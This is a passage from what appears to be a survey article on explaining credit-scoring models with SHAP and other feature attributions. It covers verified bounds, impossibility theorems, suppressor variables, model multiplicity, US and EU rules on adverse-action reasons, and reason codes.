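More training cannot fully solve the problem, because the data may not determine the answer. When H always equals U, the records cannot distinguish the credit model from its twin that uses H, so they cannot show which input a prediction should be attributed to. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for explanations that are true to the data. Such explanations may help an auditor decide what to investigate, but they cannot establish why a specific model refused someone.

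### Guaranteed bounds on the exact values

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) return to exact values in *Verified SHAP*, using techniques developed to prove that a network behaves safely. Their method, branch and bound, divides the subsets into groups, called branches, and calculates a lower and an upper limit on the input's contribution within each one. Adding up the limits, weighted by each branch's share of the Shapley formula, gives a lower and an upper limit on the Shapley value. If these limits are too far apart, the method splits a branch in two, according to whether some other input is present.

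For L in the credit model, the first branch contains every subset of U and H. L adds between 0.20 and 0.50 to each, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Splitting on U gives one branch where L always adds 0.20 and another where it always adds 0.50. Each has a weight of ½, so the value is exactly 0.35. The method doesn't need to split on H, because H doesn't change what L adds. In general, a branch with s decided inputs, r of them present, has weight 1/[(s + 1) C(s, r)], so the method can weight millions of subsets without listing them.

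The limits come from passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. They are tight where the network is nearly linear, so the running time depends on how many splits it takes to reach such regions. Boetius and colleagues measured the median time to explain one row, using 100 background rows and a single data-centre graphics processor:

| Dataset | Inputs | Enumeration | Bounds within ±10% | Bounds within ±1% | Exact |
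|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Failed | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | Failed | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | Failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Failed | 49 s | 322 s | Failed |
| Annealing | 38 | Failed | 269 s | Failed | Failed |
| Sonar | 60 | Failed | 13 s | Failed | Failed |

The percentages are relative to the network's output, and "failed" means the method ran out of memory or exceeded ten minutes. The number of inputs predicts the running time poorly. Rough bounds took 13 seconds with 60 inputs but 269 seconds with 38, and on three other datasets, with 28 to 58 inputs, the method never produced tight bounds. The width of the first bounds is a good early predictor of a slow run.

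Computing exact values for 10,000 card applicants, at 133 seconds each, would take 15 days on one processor. Exact computation is too slow for routine use, but it is practical for a disputed decision or for checking a faster estimator on a sample. Boetius and colleagues ran such a check and confirmed that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP. The regression-adjusted method with trees did well on some networks and badly on others.

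### When two inputs have nearly equal scores

A small estimation error is usually harmless, but it can change which inputs appear on a short list. Suppose a lender reports the four largest attributions, and the true values of the fourth and fifth are 0.041 and 0.040. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.002, the estimates will rank these two inputs in the wrong order 36% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5% takes about 31 times as many evaluations.

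Boetius and colleagues point out that a single run of an estimator does not show how much its results vary between runs. Fixing the random seed hides this variation by giving the applicant the same list every time, whether or not it is right. Repeating the estimate with different seeds reveals the variation but takes longer. On the mushroom data, 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. On the card data, they took 123 seconds, slightly less than the exact calculation.

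With guaranteed bounds, the order of two inputs is certain once their ranges no longer overlap. For the applicant who scores 0.70, bounds of ±10% of the output, centred on the true values, would put L between 0.28 and 0.42 and U between 0.18 and 0.32. These ranges overlap, so the order would be uncertain. Bounds of ±1% would separate them. If two ranges still overlap when the lender runs out of time, the lender can honestly report only a tie.

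Even exact values are exact only for the chosen background rows. If half of the population has a late payment, the share in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For an applicant with a late payment, the contribution of the term 0.20L to L's marginal SHAP value therefore has a standard error of 0.01, ten times the gap between the fourth and fifth inputs above. Using 10,000 background rows would reduce this standard error to 0.001, but KernelSHAP would need 100 times as much computation.

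## When attributions fail to describe the model

Even an exactly computed attribution can mislead. L's Shapley value of 0.35 is its correct share of the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score, but people often want to know something else, such as whether changing an input would lower the score.

### Guessing from a correct attribution

Suppose a model has one input, card utilisation, and gives a score of 0.20 at the baseline of 20% utilisation and 0.50 at the applicant's 90%. Any complete attribution method must attribute 0.30 to utilisation, whether the score is still rising at 90% or has peaked at 0.60 at 80% utilisation and is falling. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether using slightly less credit would help.

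Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A user sees an input's attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, for instance that the score rises with the input or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, both for the least favourable model. The theorem is

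specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already add up to 1.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution value. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the applicant, and its slope changes farther away, where some of the baseline rows lie, to give the attribution the chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution. The construction uses only piecewise linear functions, which networks with max(0, ·) units can reproduce exactly. It requires inputs with more than a few possible values, so it does not apply to L and U.

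This is a worst-case result, and typical models might be easier to interpret, but Bilodeau and colleagues also find frequent errors in very simple models. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline rows that have mean 0 and variance 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

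They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets, then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The tests used only 20 rows per dataset and mostly covered changes of up to 10% of an input's range, so they do not show how well SHAP predicts the effect of a large change.

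*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a linear summary cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. This understates the earlier result, whose counterexamples can be as simple as the utilisation curve above. The paper presents theorems in which attribution fails on simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the credit model, L and U together would get 0.60, so there would be no joint effect to divide between them, but the applicant would still not know what happens if only one of them changes.

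A simpler remedy is to rerun the model with different inputs. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether small changes to ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. At a million evaluations per second, this would take 0.02 seconds.

### What an explanation rules out

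*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. Applied to lending, its test compares two sets of models. The first contains every model that the lender might be using and that gives the applicant's known score. The second contains only the models from the first set that would also produce the explanation the applicant received. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first.

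The paper measures complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the functions in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a sample of points. Counting the models an explanation excludes would not work, because almost any explanation excludes a few odd ones.

If the lender's model is known to be linear, the applicant's score and gradient together determine the whole model. But if it could be any differentiable function, the gradient gives no information about the model's output for anyone else in the sample, because any such function can be altered in a tiny region around the applicant to have the required gradient without changing those other outputs.

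SHAP can also be defeated, even though it averages over the population. An applicant's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for rows that share at least one value with the applicant. When inputs are continuous, other people almost never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough decision tree can therefore put each of those people in a tiny leaf of their own, give them any score, and still produce the required SHAP values for the applicant.

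Günther and colleagues studied two other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual is another set of input values that would get the opposite decision. An anchor is a rule, such as "utilisation above 80% and income below $40,000". Most cases that meet the rule get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
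| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |

The lender can therefore make an explanation informative by disclosing something about the model, or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. The model also has to be simple in a way that its gradient reflects. A function with tiny, steep wiggles can stay very close to a straight line, but its gradient at one point reveals only the wiggle.

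SHAP is informative for a model with a few yes-or-no inputs, such as the credit model. If the applicant scores 0.70 and the SHAP values add up to 0.375, the average score must be 0.325, which rules out many other models. SHAP may not be informative when inputs duplicate each other, because marginal SHAP values then depend partly on scores for applicants who cannot exist. Günther and colleagues give an example with two identical inputs and a known average score, where the SHAP values give no information about how the model treats real cases.

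Their definition is strict. In an additive model, SHAP recovers exactly what each input's curve contributed, yet it counts as uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because the applicant learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else. A refused applicant may not care how it treats others. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods themselves evaluate the model at other points, and that an explanation is hard or impossible to judge in isolation. This reply is more convincing for an auditor, who needs to know how the model behaves in general, than for an applicant.

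The positive results are also limited, because an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount. Limiting how fast the gradient can change makes it informative in this sense, but nobody has worked out how tight the limit must be for the explanation to be useful.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some attributions describe the model correctly but mislead people about the world. Suppose that only regular income affects default, and that a lender records total income, x₁, and one-off income such as a bonus, x₂. Regular income is then x₁ − x₂, so the best model uses that difference. One-off income is a suppressor variable. If it is independent of regular income, it has no relationship with default, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from total income.

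Suppose an applicant's regular income is 1 unit above average and their one-off income is 2 units above average, so total income is x₁ = 3 and one-off income is x₂ = 2. Marginal SHAP gives total income +3 and one-off income −2. If the two kinds of income are normally distributed with equal variances, conditional SHAP gives +1.25 and −0.25. In both versions, the one-off income appears to count against the applicant.

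Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, treat this as a systematic failure. They list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. They argue that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome, and that people already assume this when they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge or to look for causes. A model can give weight to a protected characteristic in a way that removes its influence from other inputs, so a nonzero attribution does not prove that the model favours one group.

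As a description of the model, though, the attribution is correct. Changing only the recorded one-off income changes the output, and a lender that dropped the column would lose accuracy. If regular and one-off income have equal variances, the best model based on total income alone has an error of half the variance of regular income, while the model with both inputs has zero error. The standard that Haufe and colleagues propose would also rule out correct answers in other cases. For example, a method that met it could not call either input of an XOR function important.

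A real bonus raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and does not change the score, so it is a mistake to treat −2 as the effect of receiving a bonus. Knowing this requires knowing how the inputs are related, which neither the model's formula nor its attributions show.

Haufe and colleagues point to a family of methods called Pattern, which relates a model's output to each input separately. In this example the output is regular income, which is unrelated to one-off income, so one-off income gets no credit. But Pattern would credit an input that the model ignores if that input correlated with the output, much as conditional SHAP does. This makes it better for learning about the data than for explaining a formula.

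### When methods disagree

Users often notice a problem when two methods give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to resolve them.

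Some of these disagreements are between correct values that measure different things. L's gradient of 0.50 and its Shapley value of 0.35, for example, are both correct, and the Shapley value also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey trace many apparent failures to such unstated choices, and they want papers that claim a better method to state which failure it fixes and what trade-offs it makes. Stating the baseline would settle many disputes about what a number means, but users would still have to decide which comparison they need.

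*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains networks so that explanation methods agree more. This might make explanations less confusing, but agreement does not show that they are right. Two methods can miss the same thing, as SHAP and integrated gradients do in the utilisation example. Explanation providers can also manipulate many of these methods to hide what a model does.

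### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

Attributions can also change because the model has changed. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Error, Different Function*, using networks that predict the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined four network designs with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), the procedures that adjust the weights during training. They trained each combination 13 times and tested it on 564,795 observations.

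The average errors ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had no statistically significant difference in error. That does not prove their errors are equal, and a stricter test confirmed that the difference was below 0.005 for only 31 pairs.

To separate the effect of the optimizer from chance, Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks with different optimizers from identical starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer altered the predictions at least 1.3 times as much as changing the starting weights did, and in one case 7.8 times as much. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

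SHAP attributions also differed between these models. In the LSTMs, SHAP gave the most weight to recent days when the network was trained with Adam, but also gave heavy weight to a band of days in the middle of the 100-day window when it was trained with Muon. This part of the evidence is weaker because the LSTM estimates used only 150 observations and 25 background points per network. Volatility on nearby days is also highly correlated, so SHAP may have divided the credit among those days somewhat arbitrarily.

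The choice of model still had practical consequences. Two plain networks produced portfolios of high-volatility stocks with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411 before costs, but one had a daily turnover of 16.3% and the other 10.5%. These portfolios cover a period that includes the training data. A linear model that uses averages of past volatility over several horizons had the lowest error, 0.567, so anyone who needs a stable explanation of these forecasts could use that model instead.

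Changing only the random seed used in training can change a model's attributions a lot. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of accurate models trained with different seeds. The paper relates this to implementation invariance, but that property concerns networks that compute the same function. Equally accurate networks usually compute different functions, so their attributions can differ without any fault in the attribution method.

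Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this instability is unavoidable when inputs are interchangeable. They call a ranking of inputs faithful if it reflects the trained model, stable if retraining does not change it, and complete if it puts every input in order. Suppose H always equals U and training favours neither. Some runs will produce a model that relies more on U, and others a model that relies more on H. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this is to report a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

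A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the difference is unclear. The averaged ranking better reflects what the data support, but it does not explain the one model that refused an applicant. A lender could solve this by basing its decisions on the average output of the 25 models, because the average of their marginal SHAP values for each applicant would then explain the decision.

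### Testing whether an attribution is right

Researchers have several ways to test attributions, and they test different things.

One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attributions again. If they barely change, they cannot be describing what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey give guided backpropagation, which modifies the rules for computing gradients, as an example of a method that fails. The test is especially useful for images, because attributions there often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, as Haufe and colleagues note, and so look convincing. However, even an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's score would pass, because the score changes with the weights. Günther and colleagues use this as an example of an explanation that is perfectly faithful but useless.

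Another test removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how much accuracy falls. When inputs are correlated, it has the same drawbacks as permutation importance and LOCO. If the model isn't retrained, accuracy may fall because the altered rows are unlike the training data. Retraining avoids this problem, but if H copies L, the retrained model can use H instead, so a correct attribution to L looks wrong.

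The removal test also cannot settle the argument about suppressors. Removing one-off income makes predictions worse, so a method that credits it passes the test. Haufe and colleagues object that the test shares the assumptions of the methods it is meant to check, since Shapley values themselves measure the effect of removing inputs. They also cite evidence that different measures of faithfulness rank the methods differently, which would let developers choose the measure that favours their own method.

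Synthetic data with known answers are better for finding failures, as long as the researcher has defined what counts as a right answer. Passemiers and colleagues included a dataset in which some inputs cause the outcome, while others correlate with it only through a common cause. It has 7 relevant inputs under one definition and 81 under another, so a method's score could depend on the definition. A method may also score low because the network has not learned the pattern in the data. Using a model written by hand, like the credit model, avoids this problem, but such models are much simpler than real ones, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on real models.

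Human judgement is not a reliable substitute for these tests. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between giving people explanations and how well the people and the model performed together.

The most direct test, which Bilodeau and colleagues used, is to turn the attribution into a specific prediction about the model and then run the model to check it. This tests only one claim at a time, but it does not require a general definition of importance.

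## What financial law and supervision ask of an explanation

Running a model to check a claim is useful only if the claim matters to somebody, and in lending, different people need to know different things. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused and perhaps how to get approved. The bank's model validators, who review models independently of the people who built them, need to know whether the model is sound. A supervisor needs to know whether the bank controls its risks and obeys the law. None of the rules described here requires attribution scores.

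### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

An adverse action notice gives an applicant the main reasons for a credit refusal or worse terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give reasons, and a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough.

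Under the official commentary by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

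A notice to the example applicant, with L = U = H = 1, could therefore just list late payments and card utilisation. It would not need to give the sizes of the effects or mention that 0.30 of the score comes from the two together. This is much less information than SHAP provides, but the reasons must still match the factors actually scored.

The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to complex models. It concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand its own model is no defence. According to a note in the circular, after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, and lenders must be able to check the approximation. Exact Shapley values are not approximations in this sense, but a lender would still have to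 show that they identify the principal reasons.

On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew this circular and a later one on sample forms, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

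The bureau withdrew its explanation of the duty, but the duty remains. The act, the regulation and the commentary still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. Regulation B's appendix also forbids a lender from ticking the closest reason on a sample form if the lender did not use that factor.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but not on this point. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes a rule in force since 21 July. The rule removes all references to disparate impact (discrimination through a neutral practice that has unequal effects), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A separate rule, which KPMG (2026) summarises, reduces the data that lenders must report on small business loans.

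The change on disparate impact may make explanations less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Even if attributions point to an input that acts as a proxy for race, the unequal effect alone does not violate the act under the bureau's new reading. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will agree.

### What US supervisors expect of banks

On 17 April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

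The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability only when it discusses conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design makes sense. Validators can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore compare its network with a simpler model without computing attributions.

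The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it applies to a network that scores loan applications.

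A bank could find it hard to validate a vendor's tabular foundation model under this guidance. The guidance describes understanding a vendor model's design and development data as sound practice, but the bank may not receive the code or the training data.

The industry welcomed the change. ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the old guidance predated generative AI and created uncertainty. Since the new guidance excludes generative AI, much of that uncertainty remains. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, but the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no such request up to 2 December. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC risk report from the spring that listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI.

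On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business, which is the office's expanded term for AI, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Issues Framework on Banks’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does not change the lender's duty to give reasons. But applicants can rarely check whether the reasons in a notice are the real ones, so enforcement depends partly on what examiners look for.

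Attributions can help validators find obvious faults, such as a model's reliance on a column that staff fill in after a default. They are weaker evidence that a model is reliable. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that people usually establish reliability from a model's overall record on test data, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. That record can mislead if conditions change, and some researchers use explanations as a sanity check for such problems. Supervisors also have reason to be cautious because the bank chooses the attribution method and the baseline. Examiners would learn more by choosing cases themselves and having the bank rerun the model on them.

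### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. National courts disagreed about what this includes. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required only general weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thought people should also get the reasons for their own result.

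In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice considered a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

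Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, applicable from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. This is broader than the GDPR's rule on decisions based solely on such processing. Consumers can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review. Górski notes that the meaning of "logic" is still vague. It could mean anything from a list of the data used to the full formula.

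Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also creates a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. It may still apply to loans outside the directive, such as mortgages. The act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, until as late as December 2027.

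### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which gives the input values closest to the applicant's own that would have led to the opposite decision. Huang and Grote give the example of telling an applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

Unlike an attribution of the score, a counterfactual depends on the lender's cutoff. The example applicant's score of 0.70 would fall to 0.20 without the late payment, 0.30 with low utilisation, and 0.10 with both changes. If the lender refuses scores above 0.40, either change is enough for approval. With a cutoff of 0.25, removing the late payment is enough but lowering utilisation is not, and with a cutoff of 0.15 the applicant needs both changes. The Shapley values of L and U are the same in all three cases.

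Counterfactuals also take little computation and are easy to understand, as Huang and Grote note. But the closest counterfactual may not be the most useful. An applicant can pay down a card this month but has to wait for a late payment to become less recent. Finding the closest counterfactual also requires a common scale for different inputs, such as dollars of income and percentage points of utilisation, and no scale is obviously correct.

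A deeper problem arises if the change affects the score but not the risk. Recourse means helping applicants get a better decision in future. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe its aim in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* as changing both the decision and the underlying facts, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. A counterfactual guarantees only the new decision, and only if the lender keeps the same model.

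### Showing that a decision was wrong

Some applicants don't want advice for next time because they think the refusal was a mistake. An explanation that conflicts with common sense could seem to prove them right. Suppose that a higher income never makes anyone less likely to repay, which is a monotonicity rule. If LIME's linear model gives income a negative coefficient for the chance of repayment, something appears to be wrong.

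Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model gives a wrong probability for at least one set of inputs within a limited distance of the applicant if three conditions hold. The rule must be true, LIME must sample each input independently within that distance, and LIME's mean squared error must be smaller than w² times the variance of the sampled incomes, where w is the income coefficient.

A downward-sloping line fits an upward-sloping curve badly. If the model's prediction never fell as income rose, a line with negative slope w would have an error of at least w² times the variance of the sampled incomes. A smaller error therefore shows that the prediction falls somewhere, which the true probability never does. For example, if w is −0.05 per $10,000 and the sampled incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000, an error below 0.0025 shows that the prediction falls.

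This does not show that the refusal was wrong. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. For incomes near the applicant's, the true chance rises with income from 60% to 64%, while the model's estimate falls from 64% to 60%. The model has the effect of income backwards, but refusing everyone in this range is still correct. For an applicant in the middle of the range, even the model's estimate of 62% is correct.

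Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. If two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision but do not, the lender has made a mistake with one of them. It may have been the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for evidence that would give the lender a reason, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| LIME conflicts with a true monotonicity rule | The model gives a wrong probability somewhere nearby |
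| A very similar applicant would get the opposite decision, and the two should be treated alike | One of the two decisions is wrong |
| Equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant | Some of these models decide this case wrongly |
| The applicant's record contains an error, and correcting it reverses the decision | The refusal is wrong, if the model itself is right |
| A fact outside the model shows that the applicant would repay | The refusal is wrong, even if the model used its inputs correctly |

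They also suggest using a variant of Shapley values to check whether the model's reasons make sense, but conclude that it would not reliably reveal even a model error near the applicant, because it depends heavily on predictions for inputs far from the applicant's.

Disagreement between equally good models is a good reason for a person to review a case, and most attribution reports would not reveal it. However, it does not establish how likely a particular decision is to be wrong. Suppose a lender trains 25 equally good networks, of which 15 refuse an applicant and 10 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 10 networks are wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This does not mean that a given refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, all 15 refusals are right.

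Attributions probably help most with finding errors in the record. An applicant who learns that late payments were a main reason knows which part of the file to check. The withdrawn US circular listed correcting mistakes as one purpose of the notice. But the applicant also needs to see the recorded value, which neither a reason such as "length of residence" nor an attribution provides. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see the data used and try other values in the model. Huang and Grote similarly propose allowing a limited number of queries, because they consider a single counterfactual an inefficient way to find errors in data.

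### Justification instead of explanation

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers, because how someone reaches a decision differs from how they justify it. A judge has to justify a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not by describing the neurons that fired during the case. Górski wants lenders to do the same, with a person turning technical results into reasons that the applicant can act on or dispute. Handing over weights and formulas may formally comply with the law, but Górski thinks it leaves the consumer no better off.

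The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Górski cites studies in which people were unsure how to interpret explanations from LIME, SHAP and similar methods, but the examples concern lawyers, some of whom saw legal texts with passages highlighted by software. A borrower reading a short list of reasons has a much easier task.

Huang and Grote, who are not replying to Górski, draw a different distinction, between justifying a model and contesting a decision. For them, justification concerns whether a lender should use the model at all, and developers and lenders must show that it is reliable and fair. Contesting a decision concerns one person, who has to find the error. On this view, a good justification of the model could leave a refused applicant with nothing to dispute. Górski's proposal avoids this problem by requiring a justification for each case.

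A stronger objection is that a justification can be persuasive without being true. If the reasons need not match how the model reached its score, a lender could defend a refusal by citing a short credit history that the model never used. US law forbids this, and the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" suggests that EU law does too. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. The lender would also have to check each stated reason against the credit model, so it would still need an accurate technical explanation, even if the applicant never saw it.

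## Turning attributions into reasons for a credit refusal

A lender that wants to check its stated reasons against the credit model needs a procedure for turning a list of attributions into a few phrases in a notice. The Shapley axioms determine only one step of this procedure. The lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with and which inputs count as the same reason, and both choices can change the reasons given to the applicant.

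### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase that names one reason for the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large US banks produce reason codes from machine learning models. It grew out of discussions among banks in a working group convened under an OCC project, though FinRegLab notes that it does not necessarily represent the OCC's views. Details vary between lenders, but the procedure is roughly this:

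1. Choose a comparison group, often approved applicants.
2. Compute how much each input contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and the group's.
3. Add up the contributions of inputs that share a reason code.
4. Drop the reasons that lowered the applicant's risk score.
5. Report the largest four or five of those that remain.

The third step matters a lot when a model has many similar inputs. In FinRegLab's example, four of a refused applicant's inputs count delinquencies on bank and retail cards over the last 30 and 90 days. Their Shapley values are 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and four other inputs have 0.10 each. Without merging, a notice with four reasons would mention card delinquencies four times. After merging, it would list delinquencies (0.70), utilisation (0.20), unsecured balances (0.10) and a recent bankruptcy (0.10).

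FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify merging. Even if U and H match for every borrower on record, "high card utilisation" and "short credit history" are different reasons, and an applicant would check different parts of the file for each.

FinRegLab's justification for adding up the contributions, that Shapley values keep their meaning when summed, is only partly right. The sums still add up to the whole gap in the score, but Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a group's own Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Under the earlier rule that refuses only applicants with all three warning signs, each sign gets 1/3. If two of them share a reason code, their values sum to 2/3, but if those two enter the calculation as a single player, that player and the third sign each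 get 1/2.

Treating card balance, credit limit and utilisation as one player also keeps their values consistent. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so combining one person's balance with another's limit and a third person's utilisation produces an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together. However, the group's value does not show whether the notice should name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

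### Whom to compare the applicant with

The official commentary to Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the average, either of people at or slightly above the passing score or of all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. FinRegLab reports that some lenders instead measure how far the applicant falls short of the best achievable score.

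On a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns its own points, all of these are simple subtractions. With interactions, the lender also needs a rule for dividing the joint effects. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapt baseline Shapley, which fills in absent inputs from a single reference applicant. The reference here is someone the lender would approve. Write D for the refused applicant and A for the approved one. For the credit model, their formula becomes

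credit to L = (L_D − L_A) × [0.20 + 0.30 × (U_D + U_A)/2]

credit to U = (U_D − U_A) × [0.10 + 0.30 × (L_D + L_A)/2]

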